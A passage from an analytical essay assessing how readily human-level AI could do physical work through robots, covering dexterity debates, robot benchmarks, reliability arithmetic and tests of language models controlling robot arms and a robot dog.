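| Perceiving, such as reading a gauge or measuring a part | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone or four-legged robot that carries them |
| Moving about and working with the hands | 33% | Robots |

Most of the remote tasks are routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. About half of the manual work (roughly 17% of all tasks) is in factories, 32% (roughly 11% of all tasks) is outdoor field work, and 18% (roughly 6% of all tasks) is in equipment maintenance and repair jobs.

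The activities and the number of workers come from the database, but Binder chose the categories and decided which activities belonged in each. The weights are also based on numbers of people and tasks rather than hours. If four of an electrician's ten listed activities are manual, the job counts as 40% manual, even if those four fill most of the day. The true share of working time that needs hands could therefore be well above 33%.

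The figures also describe an economy devoted entirely to growth, so they leave out cooks, cleaners, nurses and carers. Leaving them out is reasonable for the narrower question of whether machines could build more machines, but their work matters a great deal to whether AI gets broad access to the places where people live.

Two other studies that use O\*NET found physical work to be among the least exposed to AI. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks on features that Moravec's paradox suggests should matter, including how much tacit knowledge a task needs and how much data exists for it. Management, technical and scientific jobs were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, used language models to split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small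 actions, and found that physical work with tools was the least exposed to AI and planning and design the most. Neither study tests what a human-level AI could do, but construction, which is among the least exposed work on Schaal's index, makes up a fifth of the economy Binder describes.

### Factories, building sites and repairs

Binder is most confident about factories. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than human ones, but they have been limited to repetitive jobs because engineers must plan every motion in advance, which costs several times as much as the arm. An AI that could see and think would remove most of that cost and handle the exceptions. If a process runs correctly 99.9% of the time, the AI only has to notice and fix the other 0.1%.

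For finer work, he points to recordings of people teleoperating simple grippers to do a wide range of light household and tabletop tasks. The recordings include little tool use or forceful work, but factories already have machines for many of the skilled steps. Automatic screwdriving stations, for instance, detect a crossed thread from changes in the turning force. Someone usually still has to feed in and position the parts, which Binder thinks a cruder manipulator could do.

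He names one real exception to automation, the wire harness, a bundle of cables like the one that runs through a car. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but no machine lays out a whole harness. Cables have no fixed shape, nearly every harness variant is different, and manual labour has so far been cheaper than automation. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps.

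Binder has less evidence about building sites. Excavators, concrete pumps and cranes already do much of the heavy work there, while people lay pipes, tie steel bars and bolt hanging beams into place. He thinks building suitable robots would take only ordinary engineering. They might be small demolition machines with interchangeable tools, or boom lifts with arms in place of the basket. He says nobody sells such machines because no controller has been capable enough to make them useful. But he also says that a rigorous treatment would grade each construction task by difficulty, which he hasn't done, so his optimism about 11% of the work is an informed impression.

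Binder considers installation, maintenance and repair harder still. Much of a repair is working out what has gone wrong, a mental task that suits an AI, but the robot then has to reach the fault and fix it, often in a cramped space. He expects robots to have the most trouble with work they must do by touch because they can't see it, such as fitting a connector behind a flange or a screw inside a cabinet. Pushing hard is less of a problem, since a robot can clamp itself to something solid. He guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few percent of the tasks.

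Few of these tasks may matter much to production. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* makes the related argument that tasks that come up rarely, outside the regular flow of work, are among the hardest to automate and the least important. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. This assumes that people such as former accountants can and will do the remaining work, which, as Lee noted, has to be done on site.

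### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who led MIT's AI laboratory and helped create the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, thinks hands are a far bigger obstacle than this. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises companies such as Figure and Tesla for training humanoids largely on video of people doing chores. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such robots to take over people's manual jobs within decades.

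His case begins with how much people sense through their hands. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and some to change, and certain nerve endings pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also signal stretch and force. Robot hands have nothing comparable. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* mentions one hand with 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, with 94.

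Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has dropped on the table, and takes about four times as long.

He then argues that current training methods can't make up for the missing sense. Neural networks succeeded with speech, images and text, but they relied on techniques people had already developed to capture those signals and pass them on to other people. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras preserve the layout of a scene, and writing had turned language into symbols. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back, so a video of someone kneading dough leaves out what their hands felt.

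Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because most policies go straight from sensation to movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan made of smaller steps and use touch to adjust it along the way. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

Later work has weakened part of this argument. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, published a set of household challenges for humanoids, which Brooks cited with approval. General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* lists what Holson thought robots lacked, including force feedback at the wrist, fine control of the fingers and a sense of touch. He picked tasks that he expected current methods to fail at for such reasons. Three months later, Physical Intelligence took on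 those tasks with ordinary cameras and two-fingered grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he had thought home robots were 15 years away.

This doesn't fully refute Brooks. A robot that fails about half the time can't replace a worker, and the company couldn't attempt two of the hardest tasks as set because its gripper was unsuitable. The cameras could also see most of what mattered. In the comments under his essay, Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling the objects apart by feel and pulling out the right one. Vision doesn't help there, and this is much the same kind of work that Binder expects to be hard to automate. But the result shows that experts,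 including one who had thought hard about the question, overestimated how many everyday tasks need touch.

### Hooks, remote hands and rebuilt factories

Binder accepts that robot hands are much worse than human ones but argues that this hardly matters for production. His first piece of evidence is teleoperation. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine with crude hands can do skilled work if its operator is competent. A reader commenting under the Inference Magazine essay argues that people get fairly good with an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after hours of practice, so a vastly superhuman AI should do better.

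The argument from teleoperation seems right, but it sets only a low minimum for what a capable AI could do. Teleoperated humanoids can load a dishwasher or fold laundry, but slowly and clumsily, and an AI that only matched their human operators would be slow and clumsy too. The operators also have a lifetime of experience handling things, so they know roughly how a full glass will behave before the gripper reaches it. An AI might do better than they do, since it could read the robot's joint sensors directly and practise for thousands of hours, but the history of teleoperation can't confirm that prediction.

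The second reply is about prosthetic hooks. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder thinks robot hands are already better than these hooks, and that the hooks are useful because of the intelligence of the person using them. He interprets the numb-fingertip evidence the same way. People with anaesthetised fingertips fumble and grip too hard, but they can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it, and the woman in the Swedish demonstration did light her match.

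The comparison with hook users is somewhat too favorable to robots. A hook has no skin, but its wearer pulls the cable with shoulder and upper-arm muscles and can feel the resistance there. Someone who has lost one arm usually still has a good hand. People also choose their work, so a list of what hook users do well leaves out the jobs they gave up. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch, Brooks replied that she had built a remarkably independent life and worked as a law clerk, but that her dexterity was at a very different level from what factory work or nursing requires.

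In the same exchange he said that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the jobs, and that humanoid companies promise no restructuring will be needed. Binder proposes restructuring the work. He would bolt the welding torch to the arm so that nothing has to grip it, lay out cables where a machine can reach them, and swap a failed module for a new one so that the repair happens on a workbench. The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Brooks is arguing against robots that take over a person's workplace as it is, while Binder is mostly describing workplaces that nobody has built yet.

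Others question whether human dexterity is the right target, even in existing workplaces. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in a profile of Brooks carried by the Deccan Herald that general-purpose robots can be valuable without it. Researchers quoted in the profile suggest adding touch sensors, or using data from a robot's own body while a person controls it, though it isn't clear that this would be cheap enough.

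Redesigning work to suit specialised machines makes production easier but limits AI's physical access. Homes, hospitals and old factories will be around for decades, and most would still suit human hands when human-level AI arrived. Specialised machines also give software little freedom, since an AI controlling a taping head can only tape things. A world full of such machines could produce a great deal and still give AI much narrower access than the same number of mobile robots with passable hands.

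### Could AI speed up robotics research?

A human-level AI could shorten the lag by doing robotics research, but how much depends on which problems remain. Inference Magazine starts with the shortage of training data and describes three ways to address it: robots can gather more experience, researchers can find methods that learn more from each example, or robots can train in simulators instead of the real world.

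Robots gather experience more slowly than language models do. A model practising mathematics can attempt a problem, check the answer and try again inside a computer, whereas a robot has to move real objects, and its failures break things. Google ran an "arm farm" where robots practised around the clock, but later closed it. Practising on a large scale could still work for short skills. If an arm tries one grasp every five seconds, a thousand arms make about 17 million attempts a day, more than ten times the number of episodes in the largest robot datasets. (An episode usually records a longer task, so the comparison favours the arms.) With ten-minute tasks, the same arms would make 144,000 attempts a day, before allowing for breakdowns and the time needed to reset the objects.

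Better learning methods are the most natural job for AI researchers, but the magazine warns against assuming that progress in AI research would carry over to robots. Someone can check an improved language model entirely on a computer, whereas an improved robot policy has to prove itself on robots. A toy calculation shows how much this matters. If a share $p$ of a project's time goes on physical building and testing, and AI makes everything else $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

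$$S = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)/k}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, the project goes about 2.2 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 2.5 times faster. If a good simulator let researchers cut the physical share to 0.1, thinking ten times faster would speed up the project by a factor of 5.3. The values of $p$ are made up, but they show how much the speedup depends on simulators.

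There is a decent case that AI could improve simulators a lot. Writing a simulator is mostly programming and physics, which a remote worker can do, so even an AI well short of human level might contribute. AEI's *Smarter robots better people* describes "world models", networks that predict the outcome of an action so that a robot can run thousands of virtual trials overnight, and says simulation can substantially reduce the amount of real-world training data needed. Inference Magazine finds it easier to imagine world models helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine motor control, where robots are weakest. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, researchers from Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the physical world. They aren't neutral, because their company's business is learning from real robots, but they have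 also tried using simulation.

Videos of people could also ease the data shortage. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn from such videos as they get larger. If that continues, the supply of useful data is far bigger than one would estimate from the number of robots. Brooks's objection to video would then be weaker, though it would still apply to anything a camera doesn't record.

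Hardware development is harder to speed up. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could hold 9 and the Shadow hand, an advanced five-fingered model, only 4. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding attempts to do better, including a skin that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, artificial muscles made from fluid-filled pouches, and joints that use magnets instead of gearboxes. An AI could suggest materials and decide where the sensors should go, but the surest test of whether a robot skin survives a month of hard use takes a month. More intelligence could reduce the number of such tests, and running many at once would help, but each would still take a month.

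Binder answers that this work could happen while factories are scaling up. There are far too few robots today to automate production, so building enough would take several years however good the designs were, and AI operators could report exactly what was going wrong with each model and propose fixes. He calls this engineering rather than new science. That seems plausible for most factory work, since the arms already exist. It is less convincing for a durable, sensitive hand, which Brooks says engineers have tried and failed for decades to produce for industry. Even Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which expects very fast growth, predicts a phase in which AI directs human workers before robot factories become fully autonomous.

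### What argument alone can establish

Lacking human-like hands wouldn't make a human-level AI helpless in the physical world, because people already do useful work through crude machines. If the AI could get nothing done with the same machines, it would have to lack something that human operators have. The most likely candidates are quick reactions and years of experience with physical objects, but an AI could probably learn both with enough robots or a good enough simulator.

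Binder's argument doesn't show how long the learning would take or how often the robots would fail, which matter more for physical access than whether AI could run robots at all. The argument fits a robot that succeeds half the time as well as one that succeeds 999 times in 1,000, but companies would buy millions only of the reliable one, and only if it also lasted, as Lee stresses. Vasco Grilo made a similar criticism of Binder's wider work in September 2026, when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth driven by machines that build machines, was possible, but did very little to show how likely it was. Researchers would have to connect a model that learned mostly from text and screens to an unfamiliar robot to find out whether the model can control it at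 speed and in contact with real objects.

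## Tests of robots run by purpose-built models

Most published tests of robot skill have used policies built for robots, and most of these policies are now vision-language-action models. These models usually learn in three stages, the first of which uses text and images and involves no robot. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who set the household challenges, told Scientific American that this first stage gives the network a head start, because it can already recognise a teapot and connect it with water before anyone trains it to fill one.

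In the second stage, the network learns from recordings of many different robot tasks. A person teleoperates the robot while a computer stores what the robot senses and which movements the person commands. The developers then adjust the network until its output comes close to the person's. In the simplest version, they minimise the average squared error

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \pi_\theta(o_i, \ell_i) - a_i \right\|^2$$

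where $o_i$ is what the robot sensed at one moment, $\ell_i$ is the written instruction, $a_i$ is the movement the person commanded, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable numbers $\theta$. If half the demonstrators passed a vase on the left and half on the right, this formula would favour a path straight through it. Many newer models therefore use methods that can represent several good movements at once.

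The third stage is fine-tuning, further training on the task the robot will do. Holson writes in General Robots that someone usually controls the robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times. Three hundred 20-second recordings would give 100 minutes of data. A robot trained this way can only do as well as the person at the controls, who usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrist. Some developers also have the robot practice and learn from its own successes and failures.

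*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), cites a Toyota Research Institute test that compared a broadly trained, fine-tuned model with specialist models that had each learned a single task. Over 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model matched or outperformed the specialist models on nearly every task.

Some companies start from video or simulation instead of text and images. 1X, which makes a home humanoid, derives movements from a network trained to generate video. Roughly, the network predicts what the scene should look like as the task goes well, and the system works out which movements would produce that. Skild AI trains its controller mainly in simulation, on a very large number of robots of different shapes, and the controller can adjust when a motor jams or a limb breaks. Some companies combine the approaches. Figure's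 *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid whose lowest layer of control learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. The engineers varied the simulated physics widely enough that the real robot's physics would fall within the range covered in training.

All of these designs are meant to achieve transfer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation as a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity. A policy trained on demonstrations has examples only of the situations its demonstrators got into. If the gripper drifts two centimetres off the usual path, the camera image may match nothing in the training data, so each further movement is likely to be worse than the last. A new table or a different lamp can have a similar effect.

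Demonstrations also get less effective as the situation varies more. Google DeepMind trained a robot on a shoelace task with 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version and 3,000 of a messy one. It succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messy one. Holson's rule of thumb is that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. A task that needs nine hours of recordings in one room would then need 900 hours after two such steps, or more than five months of eight-hour working days for one operator.

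### Fourteen tasks at five levels of readiness

Rivière and Denain rated fourteen tasks in February 2026. They judged each task by the robot that did it best, humanoid or not, and excluded robots that follow a script or depend on a teleoperator.

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
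| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
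| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks were in real use, but only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks was. Navigation tolerates larger errors, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. A navigating robot also doesn't have to manage contact forces, and what it learns in simulation carries over better to the real world.

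Warehouse picking is the exception among the manipulation tasks. Amazon's Vulcan is a robotic arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, and it can handle books, bottles and a bag of Skittles without crushing them. It works at close to human speed and calls a person for the rare item it can't handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. But Vulcan can barely move from its spot and works in an area without people. Amazon can arrange the warehouse to suit the arm, which isn't possible on a building site or in a family kitchen.

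Package sorting is somewhat harder. In an uncut one-hour video, a Figure humanoid moved parcels between conveyor belts, turned them so a scanner could read the barcodes, and flattened plastic mailers, which it handled more gently than cardboard boxes. It succeeded more than 95% of the time but was about four times slower than an average worker. Figure didn't show it handling other kinds of packages.

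Rivière and Denain's test for cable insertion is to connect three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer so that it boots. No robot had tried this demanding task. One laboratory robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without failure, taking 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If true, this is a strong result, because cables twist and sag, and it suggests that robots may soon be able to handle Binder's wire harness. But a battery pack on a production line is much easier to reach into than a cramped PC case.

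Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held shelf planks in position while a person drove all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. This falls far short of the 2016 survey's LEGO milestone.

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the item. Physical Intelligence's robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans and about twenty times for an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle. A robot that is 2.5 times slower than a worker but runs 20 hours a day does eight hours of human work a day, and few people mind if laundry takes longer while they are out. A robot ten times slower than a worker would do only two hours of human work in the same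 20 hours.

### Ten steps at 95%

Long tasks are hard partly because small failure rates add up. If a task has $n$ steps and each one independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing the whole task is

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will fail at a ten-step job about 40% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. To complete the job 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.9% of the time.

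The effect is greater in longer tasks. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a video of Figure's Helix 02 system unloading and reloading a dishwasher, with 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The humanoid closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts it filmed. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, about half of all attempts would complete all 61. At 95%, only about one in 23 would, but filming enough attempts could still produce the same video.

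The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that can recover from mistakes. If the robot noticed every failed step and could retry it once, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the ten-step task about 98% of the time. If it noticed only half of its failures, it would complete the task about 77% of the time. Noticing mistakes therefore matters about as much as dexterity. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, says the hardest part of practical work for humanoids is recognising that something has gone wrong and then deciding what to do next. Retrying can't fix some mistakes, such as burning an omelette, which is one reason cooking ranks so low in Epoch AI's review.

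### Unfamiliar homes and a car factory

The most informative result since the review comes from Figure, which reported in September 2026 that robots running its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had never trained. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure also tested a model that had the same task-specific training but had not first learned from Index, the company's large collection of data on human behaviour. That model succeeded in 9% of trials.

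This is direct evidence of transfer, which most earlier demonstrations didn't test. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company gathers data from ordinary people through a phone app, after it tried to buy data and found the quality and variety too low. The gain in unfamiliar homes is evidence that recordings of people can ease the data shortage, and it weakens Brooks's objection to them, although towels, toys and bedding don't need precise handling.

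The rise in whole-task success from 9% to 56% could reflect a smaller improvement on each step. If each chore had ten independent steps, the robots' success rate per step would have risen from about 79% to 94%. A similar improvement again would bring whole-task success to around 85%, so progress could look sudden. But the robots had practised the same kinds of chore elsewhere, so the trials tested them in new rooms and with new objects, not on new tasks. Laundry and tidying were also the two household tasks that Epoch AI had rated highest.

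Google DeepMind's 2026 results show that a robot's success depends heavily on its hand and the task. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper half. A smaller version can adapt to a new type of robot with a few hours of data. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's success rates for the humanoid picking things up as 76% from a shelf, 68% from a table and 46% from the floor.

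With five-fingered hands, the humanoid unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, probably because screwing it in requires lining up the thread first. It tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts, closed a ziplock bag in 40% and used a dustpan in 32%. These rates are low, but in February Epoch AI's reviewers had found no robot that could close a trash bag.

Parada (2026) announced the next version on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), gives the company's figures. Success rates rose by 30 to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster, across more than 200 real-world tasks such as pipetting liquids and tying a bow on a gift box. A 100% rise means the rate doubled, which could be from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%.

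The company also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. Another model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

That is a good result for a humanoid outside the laboratory, but the task is close to the warehouse picking that fixed arms already do successfully more than 99% of the time. If the robot handled one bracket a minute and each bracket counted as one attempt, somebody would have to step in about every 25 minutes at a 96% success rate, compared with about every 17 hours at 99.9%. Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, the time the task took or the speed of the line. If the figure came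 from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it came from 960 in 1,000, the true rate would almost certainly be between 94% and 98%.

### Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games

Companies choose most of these tasks themselves. Holson's challenges are an exception, and they give some idea of how fast the field is moving. Holson was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2025, because he thought people mostly want robots that do chores. In September he published fifteen challenges in five groups, filmed himself doing them, and promised a medal to the first robot to complete each one. Entrants had to send an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

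He meant the challenges partly as a prediction. He expected robots to win some bronze medals within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year to a year and a half. He estimated that one challenge, hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, would take 3 to 10 years. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October with a robot that got through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Physical Intelligence published its attempts in December, and by Scientific American's count it had completed 11 of the 15 challenges.

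The company's robots couldn't sense force directly, but their wrist cameras were close enough to see the rubber fingertips bend or the knife press into the bread, and the policy could estimate the force from that. Holson cut his estimate for home robots to at least six years, but no further, because going from a video to a product takes a long time. He pointed out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

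He also said that the successes might be narrow, and that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. Rivière and Denain noticed a sign of this in the video of the robot using a key. The robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

His second set, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, targets the remaining gaps. Several tasks depend on speed, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away or throwing a yo-yo. Others need strength and a firm grip, such as driving a nail flush with the wood using an ordinary hammer. The hardest may be putting on a duvet cover, for which a robot gets 46 minutes. Another task responds to readers who thought the first round's cleaning was mostly for show by requiring the robot to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no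 residue.

Four tasks from the first round were still unsolved at that point: a self-closing push door, the dress shirt, an orange peeled without a tool, and a stricter, one-handed version of the key task. A robot may have since peeled the orange. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a humanoid peel one by hand in April, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot.

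The robot games returned in August 2026 and showed much the same contrast that had bothered Holson a year earlier. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two humanoids ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, and then crashed into a padded wall. The robots were much worse at practical work such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

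### How much to trust a demonstration

A genuine video of a robot doing a task autonomously, even once, shows that its hardware is good enough for that task. If a robot with a two-fingered gripper and a few cameras can spread peanut butter, the task doesn't require a better hand. Like skilled teleoperation, one success sets a minimum for what a competent controller could do with the hardware. A failure is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the hardware or in the policy.

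Videos are much weaker evidence about reliability, and some don't establish that the robot acted without human help. Rivière and Denain looked at a video of 1X's home robot watering plants, and the robot didn't appear to be autonomous. Companies also speed up their footage, by as much as ten times in some videos of robots tidying bedrooms. For his second round, Holson gave up on requiring videos to run at normal speed.

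Published success rates are better, but it makes little sense to rank robots by them. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, while Figure's robots succeeded 56% of the time in strangers' homes. Figure's result is arguably more impressive, because homes vary far more than napkins do. On Holson's tasks, Physical Intelligence's robots had a 52% success rate but got 72% of the way through on average, so the same attempts can yield two quite different scores.

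The most convincing tests so far are those where someone outside the company chose the tasks, the robot worked in an unfamiliar place, or the video ran long enough to show mistakes. No published test combines all three. Even a test that did would measure only one policy after one course of training, often with hours of new data for each task. An AI that learned new chores as readily as Cotra expects might do far better with the same robot.

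## Tests of general-purpose language models as robot controllers

General-purpose language models are the closest existing match to the AI in Binder's argument, because they learn mostly from text, images and code, and engineers can then use them to control machines. At first the models only planned. In Google's SayCan, released in April 2022, a language model split a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, and separate software moved the robot (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Models struggled even when they didn't have to control the robot's movements. In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench (2025), the best language model scored 40% on household errands with a wheeled robot, while people scored 95%.

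In 2026 testers began letting language models choose the movements too. The results range from complete failure to near-perfect scores, and much of the difference comes from how each test connected the model to the robot.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The most systematic comparison is the July 2026 study by Berman and colleagues, in which twelve models controlled a simulated robot dog, humanoid and arm. The models used the four connections described earlier: direct control, writing code, training a new policy and supervising a ready-made one. To train a policy, the model had to design the reward, the network and the training schedule. As a supervisor, it could accept, change or replace the movements the policy proposed.

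Speed alone rules out direct control of a legged robot for now. Models that answered without reasoning first managed 0.2 to 0.4 of the 83 or so commands needed each second, so they were too slow by a factor of

$$\frac{83}{0.4} \approx 210 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{83}{0.2} \approx 415$$

Berman and colleagues paused the simulation of the legged robots while waiting for the model's output, so their results are best read as what the models might do if they were hundreds of times faster.

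Even with the pause, the models did badly at controlling the legs directly. They did better when writing code. Three Claude models wrote programs that balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds, which the team considered long enough to show stable balance. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor.

The arm is a fairer test because it stays still while the model computes its next action. Each model attempted each of 40 kitchen tasks five times. Under direct control, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and several models completed none. Newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones, so they failed later in the task.

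Every model did much better when it supervised a ready-made policy called MolmoAct, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overruled the policy in cases where the policy would have succeeded. Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself, and Mythos Preview solved a fair share of those.

One small aid made a surprisingly large difference. The team gave the models a red X that could be moved over the image from the gripper's camera to identify the object at that point and measure how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which contain much the same information spread over the whole image, hardly helped. A figure like 5.5% therefore depends on the tools a model is given as well as on the model itself.

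The best way to connect a language model to a robot can also change from one generation of models to the next. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control the same two-armed robot in three ways, with 20 scenes per test. When the model wrote a conventional control program, the robot succeeded 60% of the time on an easier test, putting an object in a container, and 30% of the time on a harder one, where it had to pick the right object and the right container. When the model watched the camera images and chose the hand's movements itself, the robot succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test. When the model could only choose from a menu of preset motions using text descriptions, the robot succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. The control program failed on odd shapes such as clamps because the programmer, whether human or AI, has to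 foresee every case.

### Project Fetch

Much of the work in robotics happens before the robot moves. In August 2025 Anthropic split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team six, and on the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team still had no connection at lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Claude Opus 4.1, the current model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and also got stuck on making the connection.

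By June 2026, Claude no longer needed the human team. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) plugged a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 into the robot dog, typed a prompt and approved the model's commands. The model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without.

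Opus 4.7 still couldn't make the robot fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards home, but couldn't use the error in each nudge to correct the next one. Neither human team had managed to program the robot to fetch the ball either, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did. None of the tasks involved low-level control of the robot's legs.

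The twentyfold speed-up was limited to finding the right software library and writing code that worked first time. It still matters for physical access. Isola described adding AI to a robot as laborious engineering, and here a model did a good part of it in under ten minutes.

When Berman and colleagues used the models to steer the robot dog around an office, none completed a single loop of the hallway, usually because the model lost track of whether the robot had already turned a corner. One model wrongly placed a small bin safely off to the left, and the robot walked into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. Under another model, the robot charged at its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it.

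### GPT-6 Astra against the robot policies

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days people had filmed it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tested the model more carefully on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot and a public ranking of policies built for robots. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task 50 times. It received three camera images and the position of the robot's arms, but no depth readings or object positions. It replied with a target for one or both hands, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles.

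It succeeded 22.5% of the time, while the best of the 40 robot policies succeeded 19.3% of the time. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.9% with the same set-up, so most of the ability appeared within one model generation.

The average conceals a strange profile:

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation with blocks | 40% | 0% |
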